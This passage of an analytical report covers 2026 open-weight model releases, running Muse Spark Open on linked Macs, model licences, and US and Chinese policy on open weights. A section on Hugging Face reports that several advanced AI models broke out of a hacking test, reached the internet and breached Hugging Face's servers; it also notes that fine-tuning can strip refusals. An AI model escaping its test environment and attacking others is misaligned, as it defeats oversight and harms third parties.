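The delay also gives defenders time to repair their own systems before attackers get the model. A security firm that used Mistral's private API to find a software flaw on the first day would have had about three weeks to tell the software's maker, wait for a fix and get customers to install it. That is feasible for a widely used program with full-time staff, but far too short for the old and neglected systems that Moonshot mentions when it argues that open weights improve security. The owners of those systems were not among Mistral's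 partners, so the model can start helping them only on the day the weights come out, when attackers get it too.

Delaying the release of one model's weights does less to hinder attackers when they can already download a similar model. Mistral Large 4 scored 51% on the Cyber Index, compared with 56% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 57% for DeepSeek's October weights. Anyone could download the Xiaomi model before Mistral's preview began, and DeepSeek published its new weights in the middle of the preview.

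Preparing other companies to host the model is the least controversial use of the preview period, and it clearly works. Five companies besides Moonshot could serve K3 on the day its weights were released. Mistral Large 4 was available through OpenRouter, Microsoft and NVIDIA as well as Mistral's own API when its weights came out.

The developer also profits from the delay, since it is the only seller until the weights are out. Mistral offered half-price access for the first 15 days, which would have encouraged customers to build on its service before they could choose another host. But the commercial motive for waiting may be weaker than it looks, because computing capacity limits sales before the release and licences protect some of the revenue afterwards. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days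 after it unveiled K3 because demand had outgrown its capacity. Mistral requires a separate agreement from anyone who resells access, and Moonshot requires one from companies that earn more than $20 million a year by doing so.

### Other releases with a gap

Each stage of GPT-2's release was a different model. In the recent cases, the developer offers the full model from the start, first as a hosted preview and then as weights.

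| Release | Time between hosted launch and weights | What the developer did first |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | 12 days, ended by a leak | Planned to host the model for a while |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | no hosted preview | Retrained the model for misuse and postponed the release |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 11 days | Prepared serving software with hosts |
| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | 23 days | Ran private tests and continued training |
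| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 12 days | Filtered later training data before the launch |

OpenAI tested gpt-oss most thoroughly, although the public could not try it before release. In July 2025, when Altman wanted more safety tests, the company postponed the model indefinitely, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. With no new date to meet, it could keep testing until the model was ready. Moonshot and Mistral, by contrast, announced their release deadlines on the day they opened their hosted services, before most outsiders had tried the models.

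## Muse Spark Open: a large model for two desktop computers, and its licence

On 15 October 2026, while Mistral was still previewing Large 4, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as the first model of its class that can run on a desk, using two linked Apple computers. Meta had already offered the version it came from as a hosted service for ten weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, by comparison, were released 12 days after its launch.

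### Meta closes its best models and reopens one

From OPT to Llama, Meta let outsiders download its main language models, sometimes after an application, until April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark only as a hosted service. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls the model the first product of a complete overhaul of its AI work. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, it was the company's first AI model without open weights. The dates below come from *Muse Spark*, a page about the model by the software vendor Mixpeek.

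| Date in 2026 | Release | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | hosted |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | hosted, with an API for developers |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | hosted |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | downloadable, Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | hosted |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | downloadable, Muse Model License |

Meta promised on 10 August to open the weights of version 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), but took more than nine weeks to do so. Mark Zuckerberg has argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI, according to the broadcaster CNA, but Meta has made only part of its range open again. By October its customers had been using version 1.3 for six weeks. The stronger Muse Wonder models remained available only through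 Meta's own services, according to the news site Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, Meta published its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B.

Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people who download it can run it without the controls on Meta's services. Tests of the hosted version 1.2 therefore don't apply exactly to the download. Attackers may be able to undo the extra training quickly, since OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss with little effort. Meta reports strong safeguards and says the model met the release thresholds in its own safety framework. But it published the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon", and its announcement doesn't mention a test in which the model was retrained for misuse, as OpenAI had done before releasing gpt-oss.

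### Which precision fits on two Macs

The computer is the Mac Studio with Apple's M5 Ultra chip. Its processor and graphics unit share one pool of memory, so the graphics unit can use up to 512 GB, more than six times what an H100 has. It reads that memory at 1.2 TB per second, about a third of the H100's speed.

The table uses the earlier formulas for memory and speed, and assumes that all the machines read their share of the weights at once.

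| Precision | Weights | With 20% added | 512 GB Macs needed | Price | Top speed for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,632 GB | 1,958 GB | 4 | $89,196 | 57 tokens per second |
| 8-bit | 816 GB | 979 GB | 2 | $44,598 | 57 tokens per second |
| 4-bit | 408 GB | 490 GB | 1 | $22,299 | 57 tokens per second |

The top speed is the same in every row because halving the precision halves both the bytes to read and the number of machines reading them. Two Macs running a 4-bit copy could in theory reach 114.

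Meta's announcement doesn't state a precision, but 8 bits is the most likely, because two machines can't hold the 16-bit weights and a 4-bit copy would need only one. The 4-bit copy would barely fit on that machine, since the scaling factors in a format like MXFP4 bring the file to about 434 GB, which leaves less than 80 GB for the operating system and the cache.

With the model's weights stored at 8 bits each, two Macs have about 208 GB of memory left. Whether that is enough for the model's maximum of a million tokens depends on the size of its cache. With the cache also stored at 8 bits per number, Kimi K3 needs about 14 GB for a text of that length, while a model built like Llama 3.1 405B would need about 258 GB, too much to fit.

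### Splitting the model between two machines

Meta's claim that the two Macs "behave like one supercomputer with a terabyte of unified memory" is true only for software that divides the model between them. TechRadar's *Apple charges over 100% more to double Mac Studio M5 Ultra memory* points out that linked Macs don't merge their memory into one pool, and that the Thunderbolt 5 cable between them carries at most about 15 GB per second. Each Mac reads its own memory 80 times as fast.

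One way to divide the model is to put half of every matrix on each Mac. Both can then read their halves at the same time, but they have to exchange results in every layer. The other way is to put the first half of the layers on one Mac and the rest on the second. This needs far fewer exchanges, but for a single user the Macs take turns, so the top speed falls to about 29 tokens per second.

Sending a token's data over the slow cable takes little time. In Kimi K3, the data passed between layers is 7,168 numbers per token, or about 14 KB at 16 bits each, which would cross the cable in a microsecond. The delay in starting each transfer is likely to be longer. Apple's free library JACCL reduces this delay by letting one Mac access another's memory directly. MLX, Apple's machine learning framework, uses JACCL to run and train models across several Macs. Some speed is still lost, since Engadget's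 *Here's why Apple's Mac Studio has become so expensive* reports that linking four of these machines only triples performance.

### How fast it is in practice

Meta tried the two-Mac setup with its coding agent, Muse Code. The model fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an iPhone app for the social network Mastodon, and edited footage in the video program DaVinci Resolve. Meta's announcement does not include how long these tasks took or the model's speed in tokens per second.

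Tests of the M5 Ultra with other large models suggest that processing prompts will be the slow part. Agents send long prompts full of code and earlier steps. The chip can process many of a prompt's tokens together, so the speed of this stage depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. In Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, one 256 GB machine running a 2-bit copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 10 to 25 minutes to process the longest texts. Two linked NVIDIA DGX Sparks took under five minutes, although they read memory less than a quarter as fast.

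DeepSeek's model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads, and Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion, about five times as many. With equally efficient software, two Macs would therefore take about 2.6 times as long as the single Mac did, or roughly 26 to 66 minutes for the same texts. A program that keeps its cache would need to process each text only once.

Better software could shorten the wait. When Tom's Hardware ran GLM-5.3 Flash on the same Mac, replacing llama.cpp with another program, TensorFold, tripled the average writing speed and cut the time spent reading prompts. TensorFold had a version that ran DeepSeek's model on the NVIDIA machines but none that ran it on a Mac, so part of the NVIDIA machines' lead came from software.

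### What the memory shortage did to the price

Apple did not start selling the 512 GB Mac Studio that Meta recommended until 28 October, 13 days after the weights came out, and buyers then faced a wait of seven to eight weeks, according to Appleosophy's *Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM now available; starts at $22,299* (2026). Until then, the alternative was to link four 256 GB machines. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) priced these at about $38,000, which seems to assume the slower of two M5 Ultra chips. With the faster chip, four cost $43,196. That is still $1,402 less than two 512 GB machines, and the four have twice as many processors and twice the total memory bandwidth.

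The setup would have been far cheaper a year earlier. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) reports that the previous 512 GB model cost $9,499 in March 2025, so two cost $18,998. Raising the memory from 96 GB to 512 GB cost $4,000 then and costs $15,500 now, an increase from $9.62 to $37.26 per added gigabyte.

Apple had withdrawn the older 512 GB Mac Studio option in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Apple pulls $4,000 512GB Mac Studio upgrade option* (2026) attributes the memory shortage to manufacturers moving production to the stacked memory used in AI accelerators, which takes about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory. The market researcher TrendForce did not expect the shortage to ease much before 2027 or 2028. Demand for AI data centres has therefore also made it more expensive to run large models on a desktop computer. Engadget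 suspects that Apple's profit margins play a part too.

Two 512 GB Macs cost as much as renting a server with eight H200s for 37 to 67 days at the summer's prices. The server also has enough memory for the 8-bit model and is much faster. Buying the Macs makes sense for a group that will use the model most days for several months, or that is not allowed to send its data to anyone else's computers.

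### What a research group could do with them

Two Macs suit studies that examine a few prompts in detail. A research group could read and change the model's activations, train small probes on them, or follow one long agent session at a time. It might have to write its own tools, though, because the two-Mac setup uses MLX, while NNsight extends PyTorch and vLLM-Lens works with vLLM.

Large evaluations would take too long on two Macs. Kimi K3 generated about 132 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's nine standard tests. If Muse Spark Open generated as many, the two Macs would need 27 days at their top speed of 57 tokens per second, plus the time to process the prompts.

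Running several requests together helps less than it does on a big shared service. According to Arab 48, the router picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer that has them. If its choices were random, eight simultaneous requests would use about 57 different experts per layer, close to the 64 they would use with no overlap, so they would share little besides the weights outside the experts. Those come to about 17 billion if the published sizes are split in the simplest way. The Macs would read roughly 196 GB at 8 bits to produce eight tokens, compared with 42 GB for one. This would raise the total speed to at most 98 tokens per second, at which the evaluation would still take 16 days.

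Retraining the whole model by the standard method would take about 13 TB of memory, as much as 26 such Macs have. LoRA would fit on two. At the ratio used earlier, its 2.6 billion trainable weights need 42 GB in addition to the frozen 8-bit copy, plus room for activations. An evaluator could use LoRA on the two Macs to test how quickly fine-tuning undoes the extra safety training, but would probably finish sooner on a rented server. For tuning the model, Meta points people to TorchTitan, a PyTorch library for training on many accelerators. It mentions MLX only for running the model.

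### Software on the first day

A new model often has parts that existing programs can't handle, so people who rely on those programs can't use the model until somebody adds support. Moonshot spent eleven days working on support with outside developers before it released Kimi K3. Meta listed support in seven programs on release day.

| Software | Usual hardware | Who depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, SGLang | accelerator servers from several makers | hosting companies, large laboratories |
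| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA accelerators | hosting companies |
| Hugging Face Transformers | anything that runs PyTorch | researchers who change the model's code |
| MLX | Apple computers | owners of the two-Mac setup |
| llama.cpp | ordinary computers, with or without an accelerator | people running compressed copies |
| Unsloth | mostly single accelerators | people fine-tuning or compressing models |

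MLX takes the weights directly from Hugging Face, while llama.cpp needs a copy in its own GGUF format. Someone has to make and test each copy, so users of compressed versions often wait longest.

The tests with llama.cpp showed that support doesn't guarantee speed. Speeding up one part of a program can also do little for the speed of the whole. Meta's new routines for SGLang ran 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast as the old ones, but on AMD's MI350 accelerator they made the complete model only 3% faster.

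People without suitable hardware could use the model through Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, Together AI or OpenRouter on the first day. Hugging Face hosted the weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered them on their cloud platforms. Customers who rent accelerators on those platforms may be able to avoid downloading the 816 GB of weights, which takes almost four hours at 60 MB per second.

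### What the licences allow

Meta kept more control over Muse Spark Open than over Muse Glimmer, which has a plain Apache 2.0 licence. Meta says Spark Open's licence, the Muse Model License, has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some businesses have to pay or negotiate. Mixpeek says the weights are gated on Hugging Face.

| Licence | Example | Selling hosted access | Other terms |
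|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 licence | Llama 2 | separate permission for companies with over 700 million monthly users | no use to improve competing language models |
| Muse Model License | Muse Spark Open | subject to the commercial limits | free for many developers |
| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | separate agreement for companies earning over $20 million a year from it | Moonshot's own terms, not a standard open-source licence |
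| Mistral's modified MIT | Mistral Large 4 | separate agreement for every company | free to use, alter and commercialise otherwise |
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | allowed | keep the copyright notice |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer | allowed | keep the notices and mark changed files; includes patent rights |

The differences between licences matter little to an academic who only wants to run a model and publish findings. They matter more if the academic shares an altered copy, because the original terms usually still apply to it, as Meta's did to the distilled Llama versions of R1. Licences also differ on whether a model's answers can be used to train another model. DeepSeek expressly allows this for R1, whereas the Llama 2 licence would forbid it for a competing model.

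Evaluators need to check whether a model's licence bans any uses. MIT and Apache 2.0 ban none, so a laboratory may retrain gpt-oss to help with simulated attacks and report the results, as long as it obeys the law. A developer's own licence can forbid harmful uses without exempting safety tests, and a careful university may then want written permission. That would give the developer some say over who tests its model, which releasing the weights openly is supposed to prevent.

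The licence matters most to hosting companies. Under MIT or Apache 2.0, a new host can start selling access on the day the weights appear, without contacting the developer. Moonshot's terms require a separate agreement only once a host's revenue from K3 passes the limit, while Mistral's require one from the start. These requirements affect researchers indirectly, because fewer hosts mean higher prices and fewer copies to compare when a result looks wrong. But a developer could also use a separate agreement to help researchers, by making hosts state their precision or pass a test like the Kimi Vendor Verifier. A plain MIT licence gives the developer no power to demand either.

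## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights, and who gains from them

In the second half of 2026, the American and Chinese governments each considered controls on open weights. American officials wanted to punish Chinese developers they accused of theft and to reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States. Chinese officials wanted some control over which weights left the country. Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 in mid-July set off the American dispute.

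### The accusation against Moonshot

Earlier, in February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of running about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) puts Moonshot's share at more than 3.4 million exchanges.

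On 21 July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones and that the government could impose sanctions for such theft. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, an AFP report, quotes his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch between access methods and avoid detection. He also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with NVIDIA's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand.

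The government seems to have published little to support this. Kratsios referred to "information", but neither news report mentions logs, account records or matching outputs that an outsider could check. Some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because Fable had come out only shortly before K3. Moonshot had not responded publicly by 23 July.

DeepSeek made its six distilled models with 800,000 samples, so the 3.4 million exchanges in the February figures would be plenty for teaching a model to reason or use tools in Claude's style. They could not replace pretraining, because at an assumed 2,000 tokens each they would total 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3.1. However, the exchanges took place before February, so they are not evidence about Fable and K3.

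The two claims about chips also differ legally. The United States blocks exports of its Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, to mainland China, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Renting such chips in Thailand was less clearly forbidden. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the Commerce Department did not announce a rule against Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips until November.

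### The companies' letter and Anthropic's reply

American companies that used Chinese models feared losing them. On 22 July, a trade group wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Two days later, 25 companies and groups published another letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included NVIDIA, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*.

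TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reports that OpenAI had signed the letter by the next day. Google, Amazon and SpaceX also signed. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them.

The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They want targeted legal action against unlawful copying, but no general limits on distillation.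 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the letter doesn't mention China.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals or a Chinese model trained in secret for the army. He asked instead for stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

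Anthropic and the signatories agree on bans but disagree about what to assume before anyone has tested a model. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei also doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. A software company can release a fix within days, but a defence against a new biological virus would take years at best, and an attacker with a capable enough model might need only widely available materials.

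Amodei's case for testing before release is strong where the harm would be severe and permanent, since released weights can't be recalled. But the same test could be harder for open models to pass, because a closed developer can respond to a bad result with filters and monitoring, which an open developer can't rely on once the weights are out. Some of the signatories might see such a rule as effectively a ban on the most capable open models. Amodei answers that testing should determine whether open models carry a higher risk and whether developers can reduce it. Amodei also says that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part.

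### What each company stands to gain

| Company | Position | Main interest in AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | no ban; chip controls, action on distillation, mandatory tests | sells hosted access to closed models |
| OpenAI | signed the letter after its launch | sells hosted access to closed models; released gpt-oss |
| Meta | signed at launch | keeps its strongest models closed and releases others |
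| NVIDIA | signed at launch; wants leading models of both kinds | sells the chips that run both |
| Moonshot | publishes its weights; filtered hacking material from K3.1 Pro's later training | sells hosted access to the same models |

All five companies hold positions that suit their business, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't refute them. AI Central observes that chip controls and action against distillation would protect Anthropic's investment in training. NVIDIA loses sales under chip controls and gains customers whenever a company decides to run its own model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also called Chinese open models "excellent", which Fortune (2026) contrasts with OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings to Washington about them.

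OpenAI's position is less clear. When it released gpt-oss in 2025, the company argued in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that AI should be "available to the many". A year later Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote on a personal X account that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". The worry is presumably that if customers can get a nearly equal model cheaply, the leading companies will earn less to spend on the next one. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, replied that the leading closed companies "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* (2026). OpenAI did sign the letter, however. Digital Citizen's *Moonshot CEO Criticises OpenAI as Sam Altman Backs Open Weight AI Models* reports that Moonshot's chief executive criticised OpenAI over its support for open weights.

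The hosting companies have the most obvious interest. All five American and European hosts that could serve K3 on the day its weights came out signed the letter. DoorDash, a delivery company that uses several families of Chinese models, also signed.

### Hugging Face defends itself with a Chinese model

The signatories had a recent example of a defender who needed an open model. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its most advanced models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face's servers. *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, in The Indian Express, recounts that Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with a leading commercial model, but its safeguards blocked their requests, so they switched to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. According to the newspaper, the commercial model was probably Anthropic's Claude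 Fable 5.

The account comes from Hugging Face, which signed the letter and depends on open models for its business, but it fits what other security researchers had said about the same safeguards. The immediate obstacle was a filter, which a closed developer can lift for defenders it trusts, as Mistral did for the security firms that tested Large 4. But this has to be arranged in advance, and a company under attack may not have done so, whereas Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's approval.

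A ban on Chinese open weights would have done little to protect Hugging Face in this incident, since the attacking models were American and closed. The incident is weaker evidence on Amodei's main worry, because a defender in biology can't repair people's immune systems the way a company repairs a server.

### China proposes to license the largest models

China's president, Xi Jinping, also spoke in favor of openness in July. Around the same time, the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's leading models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure,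 and to keep AI under human control.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights, important checkpoints or source code of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in a major public evaluation, whether for performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

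The limit on computation affects no released Chinese model, because the largest have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach 10²⁶ only after training on about 160 trillion tokens. The limit on size matters more, because four Chinese models, including K3, exceed it and Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The top-ten condition is the vaguest and could cover much smaller models, because the draft names no ranking body and lists several things to rank.

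The draft has large exceptions. It doesn't cover weights that are already public, so K3 stays available. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports of open-source AI would get simplified procedures, such as automatic licences. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) points out that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs.

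If the government grants automatic licences freely, little will change. If it grants them sparingly, foreign users will still be able to send prompts to Moonshot but won't be able to download its next model, which could make an open-weight supplier more like a closed one. Foreign hosts might also lose business to the developer, because deploying a covered model abroad would count as an export, and a Chinese developer that does so on its own overseas servers could get an automatic licence.

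A temporary rule took effect immediately, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version is issued. Companies must register when they sell or license the technology abroad. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights. On 4 November, before comments on the draft closed on 15 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which at 2.8 trillion parameters is well over the size limit. So the draft did not stop large releases in its first weeks, and it gives developers a reason to publish before the final rule arrives.

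### The House chairmen's report

Two US House committees had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese models since April. On 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) announced that the inquiry was continuing. In a letter to DoorDash that week, the chairmen acknowledged that companies choose these models for "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" and to avoid depending on a few suppliers.

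Their report of 20 November examines three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its coding tool Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The chairmen found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, and that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

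Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises the 12 recommendations. The chairmen want Chinese models kept out of federal systems and contract work, and removed from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The chairmen also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training.

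These measures are much narrower than a general ban, which courts might strike down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that a ban could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, since the models are freely available online. Rules on government purchases are easier to defend, and companies that sell to the government may find it simpler to stop using Chinese models altogether. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees that it would explore phasing them out.

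Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, says the chairmen are vague about the danger. They warn that ordinary security checks might miss problems in Chinese models, but this is probably true of any model. DoorDash already treats everything its models produce as untrusted. Uren thinks commercial dependence is the more serious risk, and that the proposed American programme is the report's best idea.

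### What the law already required

The American government had considered restrictions before. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended monitoring the models instead of restricting them, and preparing to act if the risks grew. A January 2025 rule controlled exports of closed models' weights if training had used 10²⁶ or more operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

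The European Union regulates open models more directly. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documents to regulators and to companies that build on the model, to have a copyright policy, and to publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the technical documents, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. Developers of systemic-risk models must also notify the European Commission, test the model (including by simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

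| Rule | Which models | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| US advice, 2024 | all open-weight models | monitoring only |
| EU AI Act | over 10²⁵ operations | testing, risk reduction and incident reports; no licence needed to publish |
| China's draft | over 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | export licence, sometimes automatic |
| House chairmen's proposal | all Chinese models | ban in federal systems and contract work, limits in critical infrastructure |

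A model of K3's active size would cross the European compute threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on close to that number, but with 405 billion active parameters, the training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest Chinese training runs are also over the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose terms require some commercial users to get a separate licence, so K3 and Mistral Large 4 would probably not qualify even if they were small.

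Some of these duties are poorly suited to downloadable models. Protecting weights against theft is pointless once they are public, and a developer can't report incidents on computers it doesn't monitor. Testing before release does the most good, and it is close to what Amodei asks for. The guidelines are fairly lenient towards people who modify a model. Someone who fine-tunes one normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, far more than any LoRA experiment uses.

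### Whether open weights spread capability

Both sides of the American dispute accept that open weights "expand access to the AI economy", in the signatories' phrase. The argument for this depends on four claims:

1. Anyone may download the weights.
2. Enough people can run the model, or rent it from someone who does.
3. The model is close enough to the best closed ones to be worth having.
4. There are enough developers and hosts that no small group controls access.

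The right to download models that are already out is secure, since neither the Chinese draft nor the House proposals would recall published files. Meta's failure to contain LLaMA also suggests that a recall wouldn't work. Access to future models is less certain because the best open-weight models come mostly from a few Chinese companies, so a single government could cut off much of the supply by refusing licences.

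Many more people can use these models through a host than can run them themselves. A task on K3 cost about $0.94 through Moonshot's API, while the smallest server that holds the original weights rents for about $1,580 a day. Smaller models narrow this gap after a delay. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one high-end gaming card could run open models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate relies on benchmarks, which may overstate what small models can do, and the memory shortage has since made home hardware more expensive. Still, people with a few thousand dollars can get last year's abilities on a machine nobody else controls, while this year's abilities require a server or a host.

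Usage figures suggest that many people rent. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter. The House chairmen warn that this understates the use of such models, because OpenRouter can't count copies companies run themselves. The figure may also overstate their share, because it leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices.

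A share of tokens is also very different from a share of money. If a token from a closed model costs ten times as much, the open models' share of spending is

60 ÷ (60 + 40 × 10) = 13%

If closed models cost 30 times as much as open ones, the highest ratio in the chairmen's report, open models' share of revenue is under 5%. Open models can therefore handle most of the usage on OpenRouter while closed developers still receive most of the revenue.

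### How close the open models are

The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's data, and the British AI Security Institute estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking skills. Hindustan Times reports that the Stanford AI Index for 2026 puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. This figure compares the countries' scores, so it can't be converted into months or applied to all open models.

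A delay of a few months matters little to most businesses. A company sorting customer complaints, for example, can use last winter's model. It matters more in a contest, such as finding a flaw before an attacker does. But the public can use some of the leading closed models only with filters, and cannot use others at all. In practice, Hugging Face had to choose between GLM-5.2 and a stronger model that refused to help.

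The small gap may depend on closed models. Amodei says Chinese models are within a few months of American ones because of distillation. If so, American developers could widen the gap by policing their APIs better, and open weights would spread capability only as fast as closed companies created it. If Chinese developers make most of their progress through their own research, better policing would change little. The published evidence does not settle which is closer to the truth. DeepSeek and Moonshot have described original designs and training methods in detail, which is hard to explain by copying answers, but a company can do original research and also distill other companies' models.

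### How many developers and hosts there are

Many developers release open-weight models, but fewer release the largest ones. In November 2025, the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted about 20 laboratories releasing good open models in the United States and about as many in China. It added that many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences. The four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters come from three companies: Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba.

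Downloads shifted towards Chinese models during 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their early dominance to Chinese companies and to independent developers, many of whom compress or adapt other people's models. In the last year of the data, Chinese developers had about 17% of downloads of new models and American developers had just under 16%. The researchers saw DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as a possible new concentration of power.

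Later figures show the same pattern. War on the Rocks put Chinese open models' share of use at 30% by the end of 2025 and Qwen's downloads at more than 700 million. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes Qwen as the largest model family on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 derived models. Download counts are a rough measure, because an automated system may fetch the same small file thousands of times. The number of derived models is better evidence of reliance on Qwen, because their makers chose it as a base and would have to redo their work to switch.

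Eleven hosts were selling access to K3 by late November, but that count doesn't show how the business is divided among them. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. Eleven equal hosts would score about 910. If one host had half of the market and the other ten had 5% each, the score would be 2,750. American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Without the hosts' actual shares, nobody can tell which case K3 is closer to.

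### Power for the owners of computers

A sceptic of open weights could accept all this and still argue that they mainly benefit whoever owns the accelerators. When a model is free, customers spend their money on the machines that run it. A model like K3 is cheap per token only when it serves thousands of users at once, so a large host can undercut a small one, and over time only a few large hosts may remain. The developer has given away what it could have charged for, so only companies with other income or government backing can afford to keep publishing weights.

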